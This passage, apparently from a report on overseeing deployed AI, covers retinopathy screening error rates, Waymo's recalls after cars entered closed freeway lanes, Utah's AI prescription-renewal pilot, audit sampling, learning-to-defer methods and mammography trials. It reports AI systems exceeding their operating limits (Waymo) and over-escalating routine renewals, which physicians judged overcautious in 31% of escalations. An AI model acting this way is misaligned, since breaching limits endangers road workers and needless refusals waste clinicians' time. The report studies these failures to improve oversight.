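So people with no background in eye care can do this part of the work, provided something checks each image while the patient is still in the chair. This doesn't establish whether they will do it as well two years later, but a practice can find out cheaply. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, published in June 2026, two image-quality specialists scored every image from primary care on a three-point scale. The researchers counted an image as ungradable if the two specialists disagreed about whether it could be graded.

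### What the error rates mean for 1,000 patients

In the trial, 23.8% of patients had the disease. At that rate, 238 of every 1,000 patients who get a result have the disease, and the AI misses 30 of them (12.8%). It needlessly refers 71 (9.3%) of the 762 patients without the disease.

That share is higher than it would be in an ordinary practice because, partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. Among the 500 analysed patients recruited in the usual way, 97 (19.4%) had the disease. The table also includes a hypothetical practice where the share is 10%.

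| Share with the disease | Missed per 1,000 | Referred needlessly per 1,000 | Needless share of all referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (whole trial) | 30 | 71 | 25% |
| 19.4% (ordinary recruitment) | 25 | 75 | 31% |
| 10% (invented) | 13 | 84 | 49% |

(The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Where disease is rarer it may also be milder and harder to detect.)

In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients who got no result because the software rejected their images had the disease. A practice that sends such patients home instead of referring them would miss about 12 more cases for every 1,000 patients it photographs.

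Most of the cases the AI missed were not sight-threatening. It flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, and 47 of 51 when the researchers also counted swelling that appeared only on OCT. A needless referral leads to an unnecessary appointment, but a specialist examines the patient before any treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard. They also note that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. For a patient who would otherwise have no examination, a test that misses one case in eight is a great improvement, but it is less helpful to someone who cancels a specialist appointment because the AI found no disease.

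Autonomous screening has spread since then. The manufacturer of the first system reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a March 2026 review. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three further pivotal studies of a competing system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

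### Writing the boundary and enforcing it

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had had laser treatment or injections in the eye. It used one model of camera and a fixed set of views. The operating boundary should include all these conditions and state what the output doesn't cover. The AI did not flag 6 of the 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. If the test finds no diabetic retinopathy, a nurse can tell the patient so, but the result doesn't show that the eyes are healthy.

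Software can enforce only some of these limits. It can reject a blurred photograph, but an image-quality score doesn't detect floaters that a patient sees, so someone has to ask about them. It helps to write beside each limit either the software check that enforces it or the job title of the person who does.

The software checks also need testing because they can fail in both directions. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) describes an audit in which human graders re-read images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The AI had called 20.9% of the images ungradable for retinopathy, and the graders only 13.1%. Calling too many images ungradable inconveniences patients and specialists but is fairly safe.

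It is worse when the AI accepts photographs that it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, also from 2025, covers 686 eyes in the implementation phase of an Indian study. Human graders found 50 of them ungradable, 21 because of cataracts, which cloud the picture. The AI rejected four, none with a cataract, and issued results for the rest, so a low rejection rate does not show that a practice's photographs are good. The AI also found only about 9 of the 34 eyes with swelling at the centre of the retina.

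A new camera or software version puts the system outside the limits within which it has been tested, until someone tests the new combination. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new trial that the maker of IDx-DR ran at eight practices in 2023, when it paired a successor to IDx-DR with a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye.

### A boundary the AI can't see

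A driving system's operating boundary is called its operational design domain. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, defines this as the conditions in which the system is designed to function, including places, times of day and road features. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had trouble throughout 2026 with one such feature, closed freeway lanes.

In April six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

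Rivers (2026) reports eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo then narrowed its operating conditions to keep the cars away from closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into closed lanes, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that the company stopped freeway rides everywhere. Testing continues with specialists behind the wheel. At the end of November, Waymo had recalled 4,488 vehicles and still had no final remedy.

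Where an AI can't reliably detect the condition that makes it unsafe, the organisation should exclude a larger category that it can detect. A Waymo car that doesn't recognise closed lanes can't reliably follow a rule to keep out of them, but it can keep off freeways, because they are on the map. This broader rule costs Waymo a lot of business. Similarly, a clinic whose software accepts images clouded by cataracts could send every patient with a known cataract to a specialist.

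Waymo also reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, a figure Potter cites alongside the suspension in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The figure is compatible with the suspension because none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not appear in an injury count. An average over all driving also reveals little about a rare situation. Riders may well be safer in these cars than in ordinary taxis while road workers on a closed freeway are not. An overseer needs to count boundary breaches as well as injuries, since breaches usually give earlier warning.

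A software update meant to fix a problem also needs its own test. NHTSA is investigating whether a late-2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Withdrawing human review in stages

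A Utah pilot shows how an organisation might move from reviewing all of an AI's decisions to reviewing none. Since the start of 2026, an AI from Doctronic has assessed requests to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. State and federal law technically don't allow an AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

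Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes an AI that renews prescriptions for 190 common drugs, excluding pain medication, ADHD medication and injectables. The AI checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and refers uncertain cases to a physician. Physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the AI can send renewals in that class straight to the pharmacy.

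TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results for the first five months, when physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations before any renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. Without this review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have gone to the pharmacy although a physician wanted more information, and about 87 would have taken up a physician's time unnecessarily. The 65 are better read as the most that reviewers would have stopped than as a count of harm, because physicians who wanted more information had not necessarily found the prescription dangerous.

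A quota of 250 reviews also needs a pass mark, and 250 cases are too few for a very strict one. If reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For 250 cases, that is 1.2%, or 12 serious errors per 1,000 renewals. That rate may be tolerable for a drug with mild side effects, but it is far too high for one where a wrong renewal could kill. Doctronic had told regulators that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but urgent care is a different task from renewals.

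Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after the agreement, asked in April for the pilot to be suspended. The state kept it but dropped two drugs (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). In October, the state brought in outside evaluators for its healthcare pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

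The newer pilots withdraw review more gradually. Nolla Health's AI prescribes eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 within about a week after, then spot-checks at least 10% each month. August AI, which runs a second renewal pilot, needs regulators' written approval before it can reduce human oversight. Requiring approval is the better rule, because a company can reach a set number of patients without its AI having performed well.

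### Auditing decisions that nobody reviewed

Once review has ended, sampling is the main way to find errors that no patient reports. A fixed percentage is a weak basis for choosing the sample size. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a month and 2% are wrong. A physician who checks 10% of them will find no errors in about two out of every three months. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the physician would need to check about 150, however many the AI writes.

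It takes more cases to notice that a system has become worse. A change in the patients, an ageing camera or a software update can all cause this. Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption without the scrutiny it got at the start. At the trial's error rates and the ordinary 19.4% prevalence, about 3 of every 100 "not detected" results are wrong. If sensitivity fell to 75%, about 6 would be. In an audit of 100 such results, chance alone could easily produce that difference. An audit of 500 would find about 16 misses in the first case and 31 in the second, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

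The auditor must be able to read retinal images and should not see the AI's answer. Mixing in some images that the AI flagged prevents the auditor from guessing that answer. A second reading can't detect disease that the photograph doesn't show. In the 2018 trial, OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 patients, but the specialist readers identified only 6 of them from photographs, even though they had better photographs than the AI. Some patients in the sample therefore need a full examination.

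Between audits, an overseer can track the share of images the software rejects and the share of patients it flags, separately for each site and operator. A sudden change in either share is a reason to investigate, though the cause may be a change in the patients rather than the AI.

### Who acts, and who can stop it

Every output needs a person who does something about it. For a retinopathy service, the list might read:

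| Output or event | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Disease detected | The practice nurse books a specialist and checks that the patient went |
| Disease not detected | The operator books the next annual screening and explains what the test doesn't cover |
| Images not good enough | The operator retakes them, uses drops if necessary, then refers the patient |
| Patient outside the boundary | The operator refers the patient without using the AI |
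| Unexpected pattern or fault | The practice manager suspends the system and calls the overseer |

Covering legal liability for an AI does not ensure that a patient sees a specialist. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI.

NIST recommends that an organisation decide in advance the level of risk above which it will not deploy a system or will retire it early, and that it keep financial and reputational interests out of the decision. This limit is best expressed as an event that anyone can recognise, such as a second car in a closed lane within a month. In May Waymo's safety committee acted within a day. But in the autumn, eight cars entered closed lanes over five weeks before the company narrowed its operating conditions, and a regulator had to end freeway service.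 Utah's licensing board had the medical expertise to judge the risk but evidently couldn't stop the pilot itself.

The power to stop an AI system is of little use if nobody can do its work afterwards. Waymo can stop driving on freeways and still carry passengers on city streets, but a screening service has no similar way to scale back. At ordinary rates of disease, the AI refers about 244 of every 1,000 patients to specialists, who would have to see about four times as many without it. If the region has lost specialist posts, or the remaining staff are out of practice, the overseer will be under great pressure to leave a doubtful system running. The contract and budget should therefore keep some human capacity in reserve, with a written order of priority for patients who can't wait.

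## When the AI hands cases to an expert

Deferred use needs a rule for which cases the AI keeps and which it hands over. The standard rule grew out of C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on when a machine that reads characters should decline to answer instead of guessing. If declining is a fixed fraction as bad as an error, the machine should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds that fraction.

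Chow's calculation takes no account of who deals with the rejected character, or how well. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel added the errors of the human who takes over, in an approach they named learning to defer. With a cost for the expert's time, the rule becomes:

Hand over if (expert's chance of error) + (cost of asking) < (AI's chance of error)

The cost of asking the expert is measured in errors. A cost of 0.03 means that the organisation would pay for about 33 consultations to prevent one error. When some errors do more harm than others, expected harm replaces the chance of error for both the AI and the expert.

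### A worked example

Suppose an AI is 85% sure of its answer and its probabilities are calibrated, so its chance of error is 0.15. The expert is right on 90% of all cases, and asking the expert adds a penalty of 0.03. The expert's error rate plus the penalty is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13, which is below 0.15, so the AI should hand the case over.

But the 90% is an average over all cases, and the expert will see only those that are hard for the AI. Suppose these are a fifth of the total. An expert who gets 75% of them right and 94% of the rest still averages 90%. On the hard cases, the expert's total is 0.25 + 0.03 = 0.28, nearly double the AI's 0.15, so deferring is the worse choice. In 1,000 such cases, the expert would make 250 mistakes and the AI 150.

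An organisation therefore has to measure its experts on the cases the AI would hand them. In the example, deferral helps only if the expert is right on more than 88% of those cases. If an audit of 100 hard cases finds that the expert got 75 right, the expert's true accuracy is probably between 66% and 82%, which is too low for deferral to help. Showing that an expert with 90% accuracy is above the 88% threshold would take about 860 cases. An audit that large is rarely worthwhile, because deferring to such an expert avoids the equivalent of only 2 errors per 100 cases.

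### Modelling the expert as well as the AI

The simplest deferral systems use only the AI's confidence. If the expert is always 90% accurate and each handover carries a penalty of 0.03, the threshold is 87%, and the AI hands over every case where it is less sure than that. If the expert's accuracy drops to 75% on hard cases, the threshold for those cases should be 72%. If the expert is good at some kinds of case and bad at others, no single threshold is right. For example, a benefits officer might be excellent on disputed rent and poor on foreign pensions, while the AI is equally unsure about both.

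A learned rule can allow for this. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published the standard method in 2020, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes it. The method needs past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer. An ordinary classifier has one output for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest output. The method adds one more output, for handing the case to the expert. Training raises the output for the right answer in every case, and also raises the handover output in each case the expert got right. The trained system hands a case over when the handover output is the highest.

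Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this method reproduces the deferral rule for when asking the expert carries no penalty. The AI then hands over a case whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right. The records must include both cases the AI would keep and cases it would hand over, or the system can't learn where the expert is weaker.

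### CoDoC, a test on past cases

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, falls between a plain threshold and a fully learned rule. It leaves an existing diagnostic AI unchanged and adds a small program that receives only the AI's score for each image. Using past cases with known outcomes, the program estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, then hands over cases in the range of scores where the clinicians do better. A hospital could therefore use CoDoC with a commercial product that the hospital can't alter.

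Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, tested the system on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
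| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI defers to first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| AI defers to two readers with arbitration | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

Deferring to two readers did slightly better than ordinary double reading on both measures, with a third of the human work. The preprint also describes deferral to a single reader, at 0.15 readings per case, as superior to double reading. That arrangement produced fewer false positives, but it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the preprint imply a reduction closer to 20%.

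An AI that performs worse than experts can still improve results when combined with them. On mammograms from a New York hospital, a different AI had a specificity of 70.0%, against 84.5% for the radiologists, and it also missed more cancers. When the AI deferred some cases to the radiologists, the combination reached a specificity of 90.9% at the same sensitivity as the radiologists alone, and they read fewer than half the cases. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity estimate is imprecise.

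Deferral can also add nothing. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people from three screening centres in Dhaka. CoDoC improved specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, but not for the two strongest, which were already much better than the radiologists.

To see whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers trained the program on the test cases themselves and allowed it to hand over up to ten separate ranges of scores. It still barely improved on the two strongest products. An organisation can run this check on its own records before it pays experts to stand by. If a rule trained on the test cases can't beat the AI, no rule based on the same scores will beat it without that advantage.

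These results were all calculated from old records. The British readers gave their opinions between 2012 and 2015, when they were reading the full stream of mammograms. The calculation assumes that they would have been just as accurate if they had read only the cases the AI handed over.

### What the screening trials tested

Later studies put AI into working screening programmes, but most of them tested less deferral than their descriptions suggest.

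| Study | Deferral | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | The AI decides some cases and clinicians the rest, in a simulation | None |
| PRAIM (Germany) | Only in a calculation made afterwards | "Normal" tags, and alerts after a first reading |
| MASAI (Sweden) | None, but the AI's score sets the number of readers | Marks on suspicious areas |
| AITIC (Spain) | The AI clears low-risk examinations while standard reading runs alongside | AI support on the rest |

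The deferral that Eisemann and colleagues modelled for PRAIM would have spared radiologists 59% of the examinations in the AI group, but about 46% of the reading time. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on each of these examinations, which the AI had tagged "normal", and 67 seconds on each of the others. The saving compared with reading without AI could be larger, because the tag itself may have made people read faster. The deferral would also have reduced the number of consensus conferences by 19%.

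Some radiologists in PRAIM read the "normal" examinations one after another in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. The AI viewer couldn't enlarge all four images at once until a later update, and consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. Switching between programs put a disproportionate share of cancers in the control group, so the researchers had to adjust their analysis. Deferral sends people the difficult cases, so the software they use for those cases should be at least as good as what they had before.

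The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, only examinations with the top AI score of 10 went to a second radiologist, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that with AI, cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and the reading workload fell by 44%. The final results, published in January 2026, cover interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include tumours that readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

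The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this measure. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was clearly higher, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. (MASAI followed women for a shorter time than the British studies, so these sensitivities aren't comparable with CoDoC's.)

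MASAI is strong evidence that a programme can use one reader instead of two on examinations with lower scores. The trial didn't test using no reader. It also can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks, because the AI group had both.

The Spanish trial came closer to deferral. It included 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024 and compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. In one, the AI alone classified low-risk examinations as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support, according to France's Institut national du cancer. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6%, but it led to about seven more recalls for each additional cancer detected. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more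 breast cancers, reduces workload*.

In the parallel design, people read every examination that the AI cleared. The design is worth copying because it let the researchers count cancers that only the human readers found, and no woman depended on the AI alone. A benefits office could do the same for a few months. The AI would mark the claims it would decide, and caseworkers would still decide every claim without seeing the marks.

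### When the experts run out of hours

The deferral rule takes one case at a time, so it can hand over more cases than the experts can handle. Suppose that asking costs 0.03 and the AI is unsure about 800 cases a day:

| Cases per day | AI right | Expert right | Errors avoided by asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 85% | 50 |
| 200 | 75% | 88% | 26 |
| 400 | 85% | 90% | 20 |

Under the rule, the AI should hand over all 800 cases. If the experts only have time for 400, they should take those in the first two rows, which would avoid 76 of the 96 errors that handing over all 800 would avoid. The system can do this by raising the penalty for asking to, say, 0.08. When time is short, asking an expert about one case means giving up the good they could have done on another.

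In a live queue, the system must decide whether to hand over each case before it knows which cases will arrive later that day. The overseer can set the threshold for handing over a case based on a typical day and raise it as the queue grows. But each increase means that the AI decides more cases on which an expert would have done better, so the overseer should be able to see how often this happens and set a limit. The threshold shouldn't apply to cases outside the operating boundary. The AI has no authority to decide them, so they have to wait for a person however long the queue is.

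### Tired experts and new ones

An expert's accuracy changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which the radiologists' specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A drop of that size would easily reverse the decision in the worked example above.

Their own system adds the time and the expert's recent record to the deferral rule, so that the AI keeps more cases when the expert is doing badly. They tested it on sorting photographs into ten categories, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Overall accuracy was 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points higher than with a rule that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but with 200 answers from each annotator, the smallest gain could be due to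 chance.

Most of the benefit came from the regular pattern of decline. Without feedback on whether the expert had been right, the system lost at most 0.36 points. That is encouraging for fields such as cancer screening, where it may take years to learn the right answer. If staff tire at predictable times, a timetable that sends them fewer cases late in a shift might achieve much of the gain without monitoring individuals. Feedback became more valuable when the expert departed from the usual pattern.

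Mou and colleagues also simulated a radiologist's working week, but they exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the size of that gain doesn't indicate what to expect in practice. They point out that a system can't detect an expert's recovery once it stops sending them cases, so it should still hand one over occasionally. Because a record of each person's errors could also be used to monitor staff, they would restrict its use to deferral decisions.

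New staff present another difficulty because they have few recorded decisions for the AI to learn from. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, built a system that profiles each expert from a small set of past answers, 50 in their final tests. The experts were simulated, and each one labelled certain classes of image perfectly and always got the others wrong. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an AI working alone, which was right 76.3% of the time.

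| Classes the expert knows, out of 10 | Rule adapted to each expert | One rule for all experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.6 to −0.9 | −11.8 |
| 5 | +4.4 to +4.9 | −3.8 |
| 8 | +12.7 to +12.9 | +9.3 |

With weak experts, every version did worse than the AI alone. With middling ones, deferral helped only if the system took into account which expert was answering. A single rule for all readers worked better in the CoDoC study, where it improved results for every individual British reader, probably because trained mammogram readers differ less from one another than these simulated experts do. Real people are also less consistent than simulated ones, and Ramgolam and colleagues warn that their method needs records in which an expert is reliably right or reliably wrong on a given type of case. Until a new employee has a record on hard cases, it is safer to have a colleague check the employee's answers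 than to run the system as if the employee had average skill.

### Handing over a moving car

Some handovers have to happen within seconds. A car with conditional automation drives itself on certain roads while the driver can do something else, and signals the driver to take over when it reaches a situation it can't handle. The driver has only one case to deal with, but may not have paid attention to the road for half an hour.

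In a 2017 simulator experiment with no emergency, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 63 metres in the shorter time and 860 metres in the longer. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the experiment. They were slower if they had been holding a device or looking at something other than the road. A fast takeover can still be a poor one, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead.

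Having little to do makes people less alert. Mou and colleagues cite a 2024 test-track experiment in which Nikol Figalová and others measured drivers' brain activity and found more fatigue and mental underload under conditional automation. As the automation improves, drivers have to take over less often, but when they do, they have probably been idle for longer and had less practice.

The driver's chance of error in the deferral rule therefore depends on how much notice the car gives. Handing over may be sensible with 15 seconds' warning of a motorway exit, but the car should brake if it has only two seconds' warning of an obstacle. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds after a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. Some drivers in the 2017 experiment needed more than 20 seconds, so the car must be able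 to reach a safe state even if nobody responds. Slower systems also need a default action, for example when a clinic's AI hands over an urgent case at night and no specialist answers.

### What to show the expert

The studies differ on whether experts see the AI's assessment of a case it has handed over. CoDoC's design has clinicians read these cases without it. In MASAI and the Spanish trial, radiologists had AI support. None of these studies compared the two approaches with the same readers on the same cases. In the fact-checking experiment, showing people the AI's probability for the statements it handed over made almost no difference.

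There is a good argument for hiding the overall score, because a person who sees it may no longer give an independent opinion. A mark on a particular spot is different. It can direct a radiologist to something they had missed, even if the AI can't tell whether it is cancer. (An AI can also withhold its opinion on some cases while a person decides all of them, but that is advisory use.)

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, treat the choice of expert and the choice of advice as one decision. For every pairing, the system adds the expected error, the expert's fee and the price of the advice, then picks the lowest total. In this invented example, a benefits office can send a claim to a junior or a senior caseworker, with or without a prepared summary of the evidence:

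| | Without summary | With summary |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.08 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12 |
| Senior | 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 | 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.17 |

The senior is the better choice if nobody gets a summary, but gains almost nothing from having one. The best option overall is the junior with a summary. An office that chose the expert before considering summaries would pick the senior and miss that option.

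Montreuil and colleagues also prove that a system trained in one natural way, by multiplying a score for the expert by a score for the advice, can choose the wrong expert even with perfect data. This can happen because expensive advice counts against an expert even when the system would never buy it for them. Their alternative did slightly better than existing methods at checking claims and detecting fraud. However, the "experts" in those tests were AI models, and people may use advice less predictably.

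Whatever an organisation decides about the score, it should tell experts why they received the case. If the image is blurred, they need a new photograph. If the patient is outside the approved age range, they should do an ordinary examination, and if the AI is unsure, they should read the case carefully. Experts should also know roughly how common the condition is among the cases they receive, because a radiologist who still expects the usual rate of cancer may be too slow to suspect it.

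### Signs that the handover is failing

The easiest warning sign to watch is the share of cases that the AI hands over. If it rises from 40% to 50%, the experts have a quarter more work even though the total number of cases hasn't changed. When Google's mammography system ran at 12 British sites, its scores shifted enough to require a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A software update can also shift the scores. In the comparison of AI versions mentioned above, the older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of those cancers that only one radiologist reads. That would be an improvement, but measurements made with the old version would no longer describe the system.

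If the queue grows while experts spend less time on each case, they are probably overloaded and skimming. Adding staff or setting the AI to hand over fewer cases will help, but telling experts to work faster will only reduce the accuracy that made them worth asking.

A stream of only hard cases is harder to detect, because the number of cases may look modest. In PRAIM, examinations without the "normal" tag took a third longer than average, so a radiologist who read only those under the old daily quota would need a much longer day. Difficulty may also make fatigue worse, an effect that Mou and colleagues acknowledge their model leaves out. Quotas should therefore count hours instead of cases. Mixing in some cases that the AI would have kept could give experts relief and remind them what normal looks like, and it would provide a check on the AI's decisions. It would also use some of the time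 that deferral saves, and none of the trials here tested whether it works.

The AI can also hand over too many cases, as physicians found in Utah's prescription pilot. A safe system will hand over some cases unnecessarily. But experts who find that most of these cases are easy may start to treat all of them as easy. The overseer should therefore ask them to record which handovers were unnecessary, and compare those records with the outcomes before changing the threshold.

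## When the AI gives an additional opinion

An AI adviser can be right more often than the person it advises and still add very little. Its advice matters only when the two disagree, and then the person has to work out which of them is right.

In this invented example, a caseworker answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions alone, then answers each one again after seeing the AI's answer:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
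|---|---|---|
| Caseworker first right | 790 | 60 |
| Caseworker first wrong | 110 | 40 |

Of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the caseworker alone gets 850 right and the AI gets 900. They disagree in 170 cases. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would get 960 right. In the other 40, the caseworker and the AI give the same wrong answer, so the AI's advice can't help.

Suppose the caseworker switches to the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements, regardless of who is right. That corrects 77 of the 110 mistakes but spoils 42 of the 60 right answers, which leaves 885 right. The advice has helped, but the office would have done better to let the AI decide. No fixed rate of switching would beat the AI alone, because never switching gives 850 right answers, always switching gives 900, and every other rate falls in between.

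Now suppose the caseworker switches in 80% of the disagreements where the AI is right and in only 40% of those where it is wrong. That corrects 88 mistakes and makes 24 right answers wrong, for a total of 914 right answers. The caseworker and the AI together do better than either alone, which is called complementarity.

### Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that capture this difference. Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and is the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer. In the last example it is 88 out of 110, or 80%. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and is the share in which the person keeps their own answer. Here it is 36 out of 60, or 60%. For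 this caseload:

Right answers = 790 + 110 × (relative AI reliance) + 60 × (relative self-reliance)

Neither rate alone shows how well a person tells good advice from bad. A person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and zero on the second, and a person who ignores it scores the reverse. If a person switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the two rates add up to 100%, like the 70% and 30% in the first version of the example. The further the sum is above 100%, the better the person is at telling good advice from bad.

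Both rates require a record of the person's answer before they saw the AI's. Otherwise, when a final answer is right and matches the AI's, it is unclear whether the advice changed the person's mind or confirmed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, found little research on their validity across fields. The two rates are still much more informative than asking staff whether they trust the system.

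In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews. They picked reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. Among participants who saw the AI's answer without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues read the higher figure as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But these participants kept their first answer almost as often when the AI was right (about 70% of cases) as when it was wrong (about 72%).

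*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two sources of loss: following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and failing to tell which cases to follow it on. The caseworker who switches 70% of the time loses 15 right answers by following the AI too rarely. Telling the caseworker that the AI is usually right might recover them. Getting more than 900 right takes better judgement of individual cases, which such a reminder doesn't provide.

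### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, May 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

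| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but experience made almost no difference when it was right. Even the most experienced group read fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of these errors the radiologists would have made alone, which is needed to calculate their relative self-reliance. The suggestions were also wrong on 30% of images, a high rate, and wrong suggestions may be harder to catch in a clinic where they are rare.

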